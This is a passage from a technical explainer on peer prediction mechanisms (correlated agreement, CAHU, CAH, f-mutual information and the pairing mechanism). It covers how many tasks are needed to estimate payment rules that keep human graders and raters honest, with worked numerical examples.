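The split does not stop Ruth and Karl from agreeing on a strategy that produces a distorted table in both halves. To show that this cannot help them, Shnayder and colleagues suppose that the two could choose the score matrix directly, with any zeros and ones, as well as any strategies. As under known signs, they would then collect the sum of some selection of entries from the true Delta matrix of their signals, which they cannot change. Honest reporting under the true signs already earns the largest such sum, so no combination of lies and score matrix earns more.

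*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the correct score matrix is also the best one for the participants, so they gain nothing by working together towards a different one. The workers who exaggerate the cost of effort, by contrast, want the organiser to be wrong.

The proof requires a cap on the scores. If the estimate also determined how large the scores were, participants might gain by inflating them. For example, another mechanism that Mandal and colleagues tested pays 1/P(i) for agreement on answer i, so the payment can be very large when the answer is very rare.

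Lying can still earn as much as honesty. Witt and colleagues give an example with six tasks and two answers. One participant honestly reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The other saw the same things but reverses every answer, reporting 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The estimated Delta matrix has −0.25 on the diagonal and +0.25 off it, so CA pays for mismatches and both participants expect 0.5, the same as if both had been honest. If the organiser had known the signs beforehand, the reversal would have earned them −0.5. Zheng and colleagues' argument about relabelled worlds implies that more tasks would not help.

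The reversal succeeds here because the organiser estimates a separate matrix for this pair. If an instructor pools the reports of several hundred students, one student who swaps the labels hardly affects the estimate and earns −0.195 against honest peers. The reversal would still succeed if all the students swapped together. Pooling also assumes that every pair of students has the same Delta matrix. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this assumption by sorting participants into clusters.

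### The number of tasks that is enough

With a finite number of tasks, some of the estimated signs may be wrong, so the guarantee can only be approximate. Shnayder and colleagues state it with two parameters. The tolerance ε is an amount of expected payment per bonus task, and δ is the probability that the tasks happen to give a misleading table. They proved that a number of tasks of order

n³ · log(1/δ) / ε²

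is enough for two things to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. No pair of strategies earns more than ε above honest reporting, and any pair in which someone ignores their signals earns strictly less than honest reporting. For the second claim, ε must be smaller than the amount that honest participants would earn under the true signs.

The proof starts from that amount, the sum of all positive entries. The argument above showed that no dishonest pair of strategies earns more than this, whatever table its reports produce. The instructor therefore doesn't need to estimate the relation between dishonest reports accurately. Honest participants only need to earn within ε of the maximum when scored with a table estimated from honest reports.

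A wrong sign costs honest participants exactly the size of the entry. They miss out on 0.05 if the true entry is +0.05 and the table has a 0 there, and they lose 0.05 if the true entry is −0.05 and the table has a 1 there. In either case, the estimate must have landed on the other side of zero from the true entry, so it is off by at least 0.05. The total loss is therefore never larger than the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated matrix's entries, and the instructor needs enough tasks to bring that sum below ε.

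The number of tasks needed depends on how many quantities must be estimated. With N samples, the observed frequency of an outcome with probability p has a standard error of at most √(p/N). Summed over K possible outcomes, these errors come to at most √(K/N), which is reached when all outcomes are equally likely. Reducing the total error to d therefore takes about K/d² samples. The factor log(1/δ) comes from requiring the error to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than only on average.

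The estimated Delta matrix combines two such distributions. The joint distribution has n² outcomes, one for each pair of answers, and the proof allows it a total error of ε/3, which takes about 9n²/ε² samples. The marginal distribution has only n outcomes, but the proof requires an error of ε/(3n), which takes about 9n³/ε² samples, the larger of the two numbers and the source of the n³.

The third factor of n is unnecessary. The proof bounds the error in the products P(i)P(j) by replacing each P(j) with 1, which counts the error in P(i) n times, once for each j. Since the probabilities P(j) add up to 1, that error should count only once. With that correction, the total error in the products is at most twice the total error in the marginals. An error of ε/3 in the marginals is then small enough, and achieving it takes only about 9n/ε² samples. Estimating the joint distribution now needs the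 most samples, and the overall requirement falls to the order of n² log(1/δ)/ε². Mandal and colleagues use the same rates, n²/ε² for a joint distribution and n/ε² for a marginal one, apart from logarithmic factors.

The table below shows both formulas for δ = 0.05, with natural logarithms and with the hidden constant set to one.

| Tolerance ε | n = 2, with n³ | n = 5, with n³ | n = 2, with n² | n = 5, with n² |
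|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 37,000 | 1,200 | 7,500 |
| 0.05 | 9,600 | 150,000 | 4,800 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 240,000 | 3,700,000 | 120,000 | 750,000 |

The real constant is larger than one, because the proof has a factor of 9 and each half of the tasks must be large enough by itself. Ruth and Karl earn only 0.195 by grading honestly, so even a tolerance of 0.1 is about half their payment. But the theorem's number of tasks is enough for even the least favourable Delta matrix, and far fewer may be enough for a particular matrix.

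### Small entries and small temptations

In the five-grade example, the entry for grades 2 and 3 is only +0.01, while the entry for two grades of 1 is +0.06. If the instructor uses every essay to estimate both the joint frequencies and the marginals, getting the sign right with 95% confidence takes about 790 essays for the smaller entry and about 30 for the larger one. But the entries that are hardest to learn each affect the payment least, so a wrong sign on the smaller entry reduces the honest payment only from 0.32 to 0.31.

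They can still add up, since there are 25 of them. For any given number of essays, the most damaging entries are those slightly smaller than the standard error. Larger entries seldom get the wrong sign, and a wrong sign on a much smaller entry has almost no effect.

Under an approximate guarantee, a dishonest strategy can pay slightly more than honesty, as it does in the example of photographs of apes, monkeys and leopards. With the true signs, participants earn 0.28 whether they report honestly or write "ape" for both apes and monkeys. With estimated signs, merging the two animals pays more. The honest payment depends on the signs of the +0.02 entries that link apes with monkeys. When the signs are estimated from 100 photographs, each of these is wrong about 18% of the time, and the average honest payment falls to about 0.272. If both participants merge the two animals, their reports have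 only two values and the relevant entries are ±0.14. For entries of that size, 100 photographs are more than enough to get the signs right, so the participants still earn 0.28.

Ruth would gain almost as much by merging alone, so honesty is not exactly an equilibrium. With 400 photographs, the advantage shrinks from 0.008 to about 0.001. A gain that small may not lead anyone to lie, especially since Ruth would need to know the Delta matrix well to be sure that merging helps.

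The organiser cannot remove the temptation to lie by paying more, because that also raises the gain from lying. Suppose reading an essay is tedious enough that the instructor wants honest graders to average $1.95 per bonus essay. If they earn 0.195 before scaling, the instructor multiplies all payments by $10, and a tolerance of 0.05 means that lying could gain them up to $0.50. If the relation is weaker, with entries of ±0.01, honest graders earn only 0.02 before scaling. The instructor must then multiply by $97.50 to reach $1.95, and the same tolerance allows a gain of up to $4.88, which is more than the honest payment and makes the guarantee worthless. To bring that gain back down to $0.50, the instructor needs a tolerance of about 0.005, and so roughly a hundred times as many tasks.

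The error per task shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so the total error over T tasks still grows like √T. Han and colleagues found the same rate in a different setting, where tasks arrive one at a time and the organiser updates the payment rule along the way. Their mechanism pays enough to keep honesty the best choice under every joint distribution that the reports so far have not ruled out, and it lowers the payments as that set shrinks. Compared with an organiser who knew the distribution from the start, it overpays each participant by a total that grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no adaptive mechanism that keeps participants honest can do better in the worst case. They assume that participants care only about the current payment and so have no reason to lie to influence later payment rules.

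### How many essays for a single sign?

The case of two answers is simple enough to work out directly, because the instructor only has to learn whether the judgements are positively or negatively related. Getting this wrong changes Ruth and Karl's payment for honest reports from 0.195 to −0.195.

One way to estimate the entry is to take the essays two at a time and give each student a number for each pair: +1 if they pass the first essay and fail the second, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they give both the same mark. Half the product of the two students' numbers is always −0.5, 0 or +0.5, and its expected value is the Delta entry for "pass" with "pass". T essays give T/2 independent values of this half-product. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of independent bounded numbers strays far from its expected value, shows that the average of these values has the wrong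 sign with probability at most e^(−TΔ²). A T of at least 3.0/Δ² is therefore enough for 95% confidence in the sign.

A normal approximation gives much smaller numbers. It estimates the entry from all the essays together, as the frequency of "pass, pass" minus the product of the two students' pass rates. The standard error is about 0.23/√T for Ruth and Karl. For the weak relation with entries of ±0.01, where each student passes half the essays, it is about 0.25/√T. The sign is right with 95% confidence once the entry is at least 1.645 standard errors from zero.

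| True Delta entry | Essays by Hoeffding's inequality | Essays by normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0975 | 315 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 1,700 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many essays because it must hold for any distribution with the same range, including ones that vary much more than this one. Taking the essays in separate pairs also wastes information. The normal approximation is closer to what the instructor needs, although it is rough with only 15 essays. In both columns, a relation that is ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many essays.

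Following the detail-free CA mechanism exactly takes many more than 15 essays, because it estimates the joint frequencies and the marginals from different essays. If a batch happens to contain unusually many good essays, both the frequency of "pass, pass" and the overall pass rates will be too high. The subtraction cancels most of this error when both come from the same batch, but none of it when they come from different batches. With half the essays in each role, the standard error for "pass, pass" is about 1.04/√T, and the instructor needs about 300 essays in each half for 95% confidence. In the earlier example, with 40 essays in each half, the sign for "pass, pass" would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The proof of the theorem doesn't require separate essays, so the instructor can use every essay for both purposes.

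No student marks 300 essays, let alone 1,700. But the peer-grading data that Shnayder and colleagues studied had about 3,100 assessments per question on average, so an instructor who pools them has enough to learn all but the weakest relations, provided the students are alike enough to pool.

In federated learning, each parameter of a model can count as a task, so there may be millions of them. Witt and colleagues point to other problems. A central server must collect every participant's reports, which defeats part of the purpose of a decentralised system. If the server estimates a matrix for every pair of participants, the work grows with the square of the number of participants. Scoring each participant against a fixed number of peers with the agreement table reduces this to work that grows in proportion to the number of participants. Participants also have to wait for payment until the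 estimate is finished.

### Why no method can learn the sign from fewer tasks

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* separates the learning step from the payment rule so that an organiser can replace the simple counting method above with another algorithm. But learning a single sign takes a minimum amount of data, whichever algorithm is used.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, and each student passes half the essays in both. The Delta entry for "pass" with "pass" is +d in one world and −d in the other, where d is a small positive number. Honest students agree on an essay with probability ½ + 2d in the positive world and ½ − 2d in the negative one. In either world, students who agree are equally likely to have both passed the essay or both failed it, and when they disagree, either student is equally likely to be the one who passed it. The number of agreements is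 therefore the only information in the reports that helps tell the two worlds apart.

The best the organiser can do is to go with the majority and conclude that the relation is positive if the students agree on more than half of the essays. In the positive world, the number of agreements exceeds T/2 by 2dT on average, and its standard deviation is about √T/2. The average is thus 4d√T standard deviations above the halfway mark. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, this must be at least 1.645, so

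T ≥ 0.17/d², approximately.

For d = 0.01 this is again about 1,700 essays. Any other method that did better in one world would do worse in the other. The organiser needs fewer essays only if they know something more in advance, for example that one of the two worlds is much less likely.

A mechanism that doesn't need to learn the sign can avoid this limit. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) introduced the DMI mechanism as the first detail-free, informed-truthful mechanism that needs only a finite number of tasks. For questions with two answers, Aznag and colleagues confirm that four tasks are enough. In that case, the determinant of P equals the Delta entry, which for Ruth and Karl is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975. DMI's expected payment is proportional to the square of this number, which is the same for +0.0975 and −0.0975, so the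 instructor doesn't have to find out whether the two students have similar or opposite tastes.

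## What changes when participants or tasks are not alike?

The methods above assume that one Delta matrix describes every pair of participants and every task, but large groups rarely judge so uniformly. Agarwal and colleagues mention a citizen-science project in which volunteers looking for supernovae in images fell into five distinct groups.

### Three graders on one scale

Their own illustration has three kinds of grader. Here it is on the five-point scale, with invented numbers. Ruth is accurate. Karl uses only the extreme grades, giving a 5 to any good essay, a 1 to any bad one, and tossing a coin for those in the middle. A third student, Lena, has misread the instructions and thinks that 1 is the best grade. If all five levels of quality are equally common and nobody makes other mistakes, these grades go together:

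| Ruth's grade | Karl's matching grade | Lena's matching grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | none | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the instructor scores all three with the table that CA produced earlier for five grades, which counts equal and neighbouring grades as matches. Ruth and Karl earn 0.40 together by grading honestly. But Lena's honest grades earn −0.32 with Ruth and −0.40 with Karl, and she would earn +0.48 and +0.40 by reporting the opposite of what she thinks. With a separate table for each pair, her honest grades earn 0.80 with Ruth and 0.40 with Karl. Lena's grades are as informative as Ruth's, so the instructor only needs to know how to interpret them.

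### Why honesty cannot be strictly best for everyone

*Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2015) proved that no minimal mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium for participants who judge in different, unknown ways. Suppose Ruth and Lena both think an essay deserves a 4. Ruth believes other graders use the scale as she does. Lena believes they write 2 where she would write 4, and vice versa. Lena therefore expects the same payment for a 2 as Ruth expects for a 4, so a rule that makes Ruth strictly prefer her honest 4 also makes Lena prefer a dishonest 2.

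Zheng and colleagues' argument about relabelled worlds has the same structure. Adding more tasks does not help, because participants in Radanovic and Faltings's model already rate many similar objects.

The difficulty disappears if everyone judges alike, even if they disagree about how common each answer is. For this case, Radanovic and Faltings give a mechanism that makes honesty a strict equilibrium. If Ruth gives a product four stars, the organiser finds two other products that somebody else gave four stars, and takes one further rating of each. Those ratings follow the distribution that Ruth should expect for her own product, so the organiser can use them in place of a forecast in a proper scoring rule. The organiser needs a sample of at least 2n other products, where n is the number of possible answers, so a five-star scale needs at least ten. The mechanism fails if Lena is among the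 raters, because the products she gives four stars are not like the ones Ruth gives four stars.

Agarwal and colleagues present estimation from many tasks as a way around the impossibility. It works partly because they require only informed truthfulness, up to a small tolerance, and don't require honesty to be strictly best. An instructor who uses a single pooled matrix can deter Ruth from reversing all her grades, but one who allows for graders like Lena cannot.

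### A matrix for every pair

The obvious way to extend detail-free CA is to estimate a Delta matrix for each pair of participants. A course with 1,000 students has 499,500 pairs. Suppose each essay goes to two graders and 15 shared essays are enough for each pair, as they were for the single sign that related Ruth and Karl's pass/fail judgements. Each student would then have to mark 15 × 999 essays, or about 15,000.

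Agarwal and colleagues say that ℓ participants must submit on the order of ℓ² reports in total, assuming that only a few people do each task. If all 1,000 students marked the same essays, which few organisers would want, each essay would provide data on every pair of students, and the total number of reports would grow only in proportion to ℓ.

### Sorting participants into clusters

Agarwal and colleagues reduce the number of matrices by grouping participants who judge in similar ways. Their mechanism, CAHU, has three stages:

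1. Sort the participants into K clusters according to their reports.
2. Estimate a Delta matrix for each pair of clusters, and one for pairs within each cluster.
3. Pay each participant as in CA, using the signs of the matrix that belongs to their cluster and their peer's.

Grouping the students into ten clusters reduces the number of matrices needed from 499,500 to 55. The instructor can collect reports for a whole semester before sorting the students and calculating their payments.

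To decide whether two students belong together, the instructor compares how each relates to a third. Suppose Ruth is already in a cluster and Omar is not. The instructor picks a third student who has marked enough essays in common with both, and estimates one Delta matrix for that student and Ruth and another for that student and Omar. If the two matrices are close, Omar joins Ruth's cluster. If he matches no existing cluster, he starts a new one.

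This requires a clear gap between clusters. The sum of absolute differences between the two matrices' entries must be at most ε − 4γ if the students are of the same kind and more than ε if they are not, whoever the third person is. Sorting takes more data when the gap parameter γ is smaller. People whose habits vary gradually from one person to the next may not satisfy the condition.

Students must also not know who their peers are likely to be. If accurate graders knew they would be compared mostly with one another, they could agree on a strategy that earns a higher reward than honesty. Agarwal and colleagues suggest removing names from the essays, so that students cannot easily work out who else is grading the same essays.

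### The error that more data cannot remove

Even perfectly estimated cluster matrices are only averages. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with four participants and two possible answers, where one number describes each pair:

| Pair | True Delta entry | Cluster average |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| r and s | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| p and r | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| q and s | −0.15 | −0.10 |
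| p and s | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| q and r | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Here p and q form one cluster, and r and s form the other. The averages for the last four pairs are off by 0.05 in each of the matrix's four entries, so the clustering error, ε₁, is 0.2. The estimation error, ε₂, is the further difference between the true cluster averages and their estimates.

CAHU is informed truthful up to a tolerance of ε₁ + ε₂, provided that every honest participant would earn more than this sum under the correct signs. The proof is the same as for CA with estimated signs, except that it accounts for one more source of error. Collecting more reports reduces ε₂ but not ε₁, which depends on how much the participants in a cluster differ. An organiser can lower ε₁ only by using more clusters, which requires estimating more matrices.

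The bound can greatly overstate the harm from clustering. In the example, ε₁ is 0.2, but clustering does the participants no harm because every average has the right sign. It does harm when someone's relation to a peer has the opposite sign from the average, as it would if Lena were grouped with the accurate graders.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A further way to save data is to assume that each task has a hidden true answer and that participants make their errors independently. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed this model in 1979. It describes each participant by a confusion matrix C, whose entry C(k, i) is the probability of signal i when the true answer is k. If a share π(k) of tasks has true answer k, participants p and q see signals i and j together with probability

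P(i, j) = Σ π(k) · C_p(k, i) · C_q(k, j), summed over all k.

The organiser then needs one confusion matrix per participant or cluster, and can calculate every Delta matrix from those.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives estimates for 18 people who judged whether chemical compounds were appropriate to synthesise. One of the two true answers applies to 61.3% of the compounds. The labellers recognise it 90.5% of the time, and give the same label wrongly to 28.3% of the other compounds. With two answers, the Delta entry is the product of the two shares and, for each labeller, the difference between those two percentages:

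0.613 × 0.387 × 0.622 × 0.622 = 0.092.

The organiser cannot look up the true answers, and so must infer the confusion matrices from the reports. Reports from two groups of participants are not enough to determine these matrices. Suppose half the essays are good and each grader is equally accurate on good and bad ones. The Delta entry is then ab/4, where a and b are the two graders' accuracies, rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. An entry of 0.12 means ab = 0.48, which fits a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 but also a = 0.96 and b = 0.5.

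Adding a third grader lets the organiser work out the first grader's rescaled accuracy, a, up to its sign. Suppose the entries are 0.12 for the first and second graders, 0.12 for the first and third, and 0.09 for the second and third. Then a² = 4 × 0.12 × 0.12 / 0.09 = 0.64, so a is 0.8 or −0.8. To rule out −0.8, the organiser has to assume that graders do better than chance.

With more answers, the organiser counts how often each triple of reports occurs across three clusters. These counts form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with n³ entries. Under the model, this table is the sum of n simple tables, one for each true answer, and each simple table is a product of three rows, one from each cluster's confusion matrix. Tensor decomposition recovers the simple tables from their sum. Agarwal and colleagues first use the frequencies of pairs of reports to make the full table symmetric, then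 extract the simple tables one at a time.

The guarantee for tensor decomposition requires that each true answer produces a different pattern of reports, and that every cluster on average gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Karl violates the first assumption because his reports are the same for true grades of 4 and 5, and a cluster of people like Lena would violate the second because it would usually give a 1 to the best essays. The guarantee therefore does not cover two of the three graders who motivated the mechanism. Estimating the cluster matrices directly from pairs of reports does not need these assumptions.

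### How many reports clustering takes

Agarwal and colleagues analyse two ways of assigning tasks. In the fixed scheme, everyone receives the same random set of tasks. In the uniform scheme, two reference participants do all m₁ tasks in one pool, and everyone else does a random subset of them. The organiser uses a second pool, of m₂ tasks, to estimate the relations between clusters. The table gives the total number of reports, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

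| Stage | Fixed scheme | Uniform scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting into clusters | ℓn²/γ² | ℓn²/γ² + m₁ |
| Estimating cluster matrices directly | Kn²/ε′² | K · m₂^(7/8) · n/ε′ |
| Estimating them by the Dawid-Skene model | ℓn⁷/ε′² | Kn⁷/ε′² |

ε′ is the allowed error in a joint distribution in the second row and in a cluster's confusion matrix in the third. The last entry applies when the second pool is as small as the theorem permits, about n⁷/ε′² tasks. For a larger pool, the entry becomes Km₂.

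Sorting takes a number of reports proportional to ℓ. But under the fixed scheme, the same reports would also be enough to estimate every pair's matrix to within about γ, because all participants share all the tasks. The saving in reports matters when participants do different tasks.

Direct estimation uses one representative from each cluster, and any two representatives need enough tasks in common. A representative may also differ from the rest of its cluster, so some estimation error remains no matter how many reports come in. With the Dawid-Skene method under the uniform scheme, members of a cluster can instead divide the tasks among themselves, and the error shrinks towards zero as reports accumulate.

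In exchange, n² becomes n⁷, which rises from 4 to 128 for two answers and from 25 to 78,125 for five. The bound also contains a factor of 1/σ¹¹, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the clusters' joint matrices and approaches zero when reports barely distinguish the true answers. If two clusters both judged like the compound labellers, σ would be 0.16 and the factor would be about 600 million. Real data may require far fewer reports than this worst case, but an organiser cannot use the bound to plan a course.

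### Eight sets of crowdsourced labels

Agarwal and colleagues used eight crowdsourcing datasets to test how well clusters represent real people. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets, the relevance of search results and the species of dogs. Each dataset had 10 to 766 workers and two to four possible answers. The true answers were known, so the researchers could calculate each worker's confusion matrix directly. They then grouped the workers, with the number of clusters set at 5% to 15% of the number of workers. Finally, they calculated how much honest workers would lose if the organiser used the clusters' signs instead of each pair's own.

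When the number of clusters was 15% of the number of workers, the average loss was below 20% of the expected honest payment and below 5% of the maximum payment. This loss is an upper limit on what a worker could gain by dishonesty if the organiser made no estimation errors. A gain close to 20% of the honest payment would still be a sizeable temptation, and some workers may be able to gain more, since the figure is an average.

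The largest dataset also had many clusters, about 115, or 15% of the number of workers (766). This gives 6,670 matrices between and within clusters, far fewer than the 292,995 pairs of workers. But if the share stays at 15%, the number of matrices still grows with the square of the number of workers. The researchers could not also measure the estimation error, because the workers had too few tasks in common.

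### Different kinds of question

Tasks can also differ. Mandal and colleagues studied a map platform whose users answer questions about places, such as whether a restaurant is noisy or serves wine. Some questions nearly always get a "yes", while others get mixed answers.

CA can then subtract the wrong amount for chance agreement. Suppose the bonus question asks whether a restaurant is noisy. Half of all restaurants are, and two honest visitors agree about the noise 70% of the time. The penalty questions ask whether a restaurant serves wine and whether it takes cards, and 90% of honest answers to each are "yes". One visitor's answer about wine matches the other's answer about cards by chance with probability 0.82, so honest visitors earn 0.70 − 0.82 = −0.12 on average. If Ruth always answers "no" while Karl is honest, she matches him 50% of the time on the bonus question and 10% of the time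 on the penalty questions, so she earns 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 on average.

Mandal and colleagues' mechanism, CAH, corrects the Delta matrix for each bonus question by subtracting the chance frequencies of the penalty questions actually in use. For the noise question, this gives:

| | Karl says "yes" | Karl says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says "yes" | 0.35 − 0.81 = −0.46 | 0.15 − 0.09 = +0.06 |
| Ruth says "no" | 0.15 − 0.09 = +0.06 | 0.35 − 0.01 = +0.34 |

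The organiser pays for every combination except two answers of "yes", and honest visitors earn 0.46. Mandal and colleagues proved that CAH is informed truthful if each question's corrected matrix is symmetric and has no zeros. But the columns no longer sum to zero, so a participant who ignores the restaurant can still earn something. If Ruth always says "yes" about the noise and on the penalty questions, she earns 0.40, only 0.06 less than if she is honest.

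The proof also assumes that participants use the same strategy for every question, although they can see which question they are answering. Mandal and colleagues leave other strategies to future work. In this example, suppose that on the wine question, and also on the card question, two honest visitors both say "yes" with probability 0.84 and both say "no" with probability 0.04. If Karl and Ruth are both honest, Ruth earns 0.41 on average over the three possible bonus questions. If Karl stays honest and Ruth is honest about noise but always says "yes" to the other two questions, she earns 0.47 without checking either, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

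An organiser can avoid this if users answer the same question about several places. The penalty tasks can then use the same question as the bonus task, so the tasks are alike again.

### What the organiser must estimate for each question

CAH needs a joint distribution for each type of question, as well as the frequency of each answer to every question that may serve as a penalty task. If answers to different questions are related, as with "does it serve alcohol?" and "does it serve wine?", a variant of the mechanism also needs the joint frequencies across questions.

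Mandal and colleagues state that, for m tasks, about (n/ε²) · log(m/δ) participants per task are enough. This requirement looks low because q reports on one task form about q² pairs, and the proof counts each pair as a separate sample. But the pairs are not independent. A thousand reports on one noisy restaurant show how people judge that restaurant. Learning how their judgements vary together across restaurants takes reports on many restaurants, however many people visit each one.

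Mandal and colleagues based their simulations on counts of paired answers for about 20,885 types of task. Each type combined a region of the United States, a type of business and a question. They treated the observed frequencies as the truth and compared answering honestly with always saying "yes", always saying "no" and answering at random.

When 80% of users were honest and the rest all used the same one of these strategies, honesty paid more under CAH in all 204 combinations of region and business, also when the mechanism estimated its matrices from the manipulated reports. Two other mechanisms, which pay more for agreement on rarer answers, each rewarded at least one of the dishonest strategies. Under CAH, factual questions tended to pay more than subjective ones, as one would expect if people agree more about facts.

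These results were calculated from past answers, so they don't show how users respond to payments. All three dishonest strategies also treat every question the same way, so the simulations did not test the strategy that earned Ruth 0.47.

Mandal and colleagues suggest future work on settings where both participants and tasks differ. With ten clusters of users and 20,885 types of task, a platform would have to estimate about 1.1 million matrices.

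## Can better statistical methods reduce the number of tasks?

The methods described so far count how often each pair of answers occurs and estimate each entry of the Delta matrix separately. Statisticians can often use much less data if they assume that a relation has a particular shape, such as a bell curve. To use such methods in peer prediction, an organiser needs a payment rule that stays safe whichever method produces the estimate.

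### Paying for dependence

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each participant a measure of how strongly her reports depend on a peer's. The measure must never be negative, must be zero for independent reports, and must satisfy the data processing inequality, meaning that garbling a signal never raises it. Garbling a signal means replacing it with a report generated from it by a fixed rule, which may be random. Every consistent strategy garbles the signal in this sense, so Ruth can never raise the measure by departing from honesty, whatever Karl does, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

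The best-known measure of this kind is Shannon mutual information. Write R(i, j) for the ratio P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)), which is above 1 when two signals occur together more often than by chance. The mutual information is then

I = Σ P(i, j) · ln R(i, j), summed over all i and j.

For Ruth and Karl's pass/fail judgements, it is 0.079. If Ruth tosses a coin whenever she thinks an essay should fail, it drops to 0.028. If Karl alone swaps his labels, it stays at 0.079, because the reports are just as informative about each other as before. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, the same swap changes an honest Ruth's payment from +0.195 to −0.195.

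Shannon's measure belongs to a family called f-mutual information:

I_f = Σ P(i)P(j) · f(R(i, j)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0.

A convex function has a graph that never bends downwards. Garbling mixes pairs of signals, so each ratio for the reports is a weighted average of ratios for the signals. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, so the whole family satisfies the inequality. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives Shannon mutual information. Choosing f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives half the sum of the absolute Delta entries. For Ruth and Karl this is 0.195, which is what CA pays them for honesty.

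### The trouble with paying the estimate itself

The organiser doesn't know P, so the obvious approach is to treat the observed frequencies of the reports as the true probabilities and pay participants the resulting mutual information, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that this payment makes honesty a dominant strategy when the number of tasks is infinite.

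With a finite number of essays, the plug-in estimate can reward random grading more than honest grading. Suppose the course uses a five-point scale, but every essay in a batch of 40 honestly deserves a 3 or a 4, with the same probabilities as "fail" and "pass" in the first example. Honest graders then earn about 0.09 on average, close to the true value of 0.079. If both students instead choose among all five grades uniformly at random, their reports are independent and the true value is zero. But 40 essays spread over 25 possible pairs of grades always form some accidental pattern, so the plug-in estimate averages about 0.25, more than twice what honest grading earns. With 400 essays, random grading earns only about 0.02, and honest grading is clearly better.

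The estimate was nearly right for the honest graders, so an organiser who tested it only on their answers would not notice the problem. An organiser who bases payments on a plug-in estimate needs a bound on its error under every strategy, including any strategy that participants choose because it makes the estimate inaccurate.

### A payment that errs only downwards

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, avoids this by not paying participants the estimated dependence directly. Its method uses a property of a convex function f. For each number b, let f\*(b) be the largest value of ab − f(a) over all a. Then f(a) ≥ ab − f\*(b) for every a and b.

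Now take any score matrix S. Put R(i, j) in place of a and S(i, j) in place of b, multiply by P(i)P(j), and add up over all pairs. Since P(i)P(j) · R(i, j) is just P(i, j), the result is

I_f ≥ Σ P(i, j) · S(i, j) − Σ P(i)P(j) · f\*(S(i, j)).

The first sum on the right is the average score on a bonus task, and the second is the average of f\* applied to the score on a pair of penalty tasks. An organiser can therefore pay S for the two reports on the bonus task and subtract f\*(S) for the two reports on different penalty tasks, which is called the pairing mechanism. The expected payment for honest reports never exceeds the true dependence, and equals it if S(i, j) is the slope of f at R(i, j). Schoenebeck and Yu call this choice of S the ideal scoring function. The variational formula is the statement that I_f is the largest value the right-hand side can reach.

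For Shannon mutual information, the ideal payment works out as

1 + ln R(bonus pair) − R(penalty pair).

For Ruth and Karl's pass/fail judgements, the amounts are:

| Pair of reports | Added if on the bonus task | Subtracted if on the penalty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both "pass" | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| One "pass", one "fail" | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Both "fail" | 1.39 | 1.48 |

Honest graders average 0.079. If both graders pass every essay, they gain 1.28 and lose 1.32 each time, a net loss of about 0.04. A grader who ignores the essays can't average more than zero with any table. In that case the bonus pair and the penalty pair have the same distribution, so the average score is the average of S − f\*(S), which is at most f(1) = 0.

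With f(r) = ½|r − 1|, the ideal score is +½ for positively correlated pairs and −½ for negatively correlated ones, and f\* leaves the score unchanged. Adding ½ to every score gives CA. In the example of apes, monkeys and leopards, CA gives the same score for calling every ape and monkey an "ape" as for honesty, while the ideal scores of the smoother Shannon version give 0.181 for honesty and at most 0.178 for merging. This does not contradict the earlier result that no score matrix is strongly truthful for those photographs, because that result covered only rules that subtract the same score they add.

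The advantage is small but strict. Kong and Schoenebeck had proved strictness only for cases where every pair of signals has a different ratio R. Interchangeable participants never meet that condition, since "ape, monkey" and "monkey, ape" have the same ratio. Schoenebeck and Yu need only a condition they call stochastic relevance, which means that no two signals lead a participant to the same belief about her peer's signal.

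### From designing a mechanism to learning a function

The ideal scoring function depends on P, so the organiser still has to learn it. As in detail-free CA, the organiser learns from some tasks and pays for others. The organiser can run any learning method on the reports from the first set of tasks. The pairing mechanism then uses the resulting scoring function to pay for the remaining tasks, and there must be at least two of these.

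Suppose that, when participants are honest, the learning method has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a function that pays them within ε of the true dependence. Schoenebeck and Yu proved that the mechanism is then strongly truthful up to the same ε and δ, and needs only two more tasks than the learning method.

As with CA, the method has to learn accurately only when the reports are honest. The inequality above limits the expected payment to the dependence between the reports, whatever function the method learns. By the data processing inequality, this dependence is at most the dependence between the signals, which is what honest participants earn under the ideal function. Ruth and Karl therefore gain nothing by spoiling the estimate. The dice rollers who beat the plug-in estimate would average zero or less here, even if the learning tasks produced many accidental patterns.

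The argument doesn't establish dominant truthfulness. Even approximate dominance requires accurate learning under every strategy profile, but if Karl reports strangely, the method may learn a poor function from his reports, and Ruth's best reply to that function may not be honest. The organiser also can't remove ε by finding a better formula. Schoenebeck and Yu proved that, with three or more answers and a smooth f, no formula that uses a finite number of tasks has an average exactly equal to the f-mutual information for every P. Some other measures of dependence do have such formulas, and DMI uses one.

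### How many tasks the learning takes

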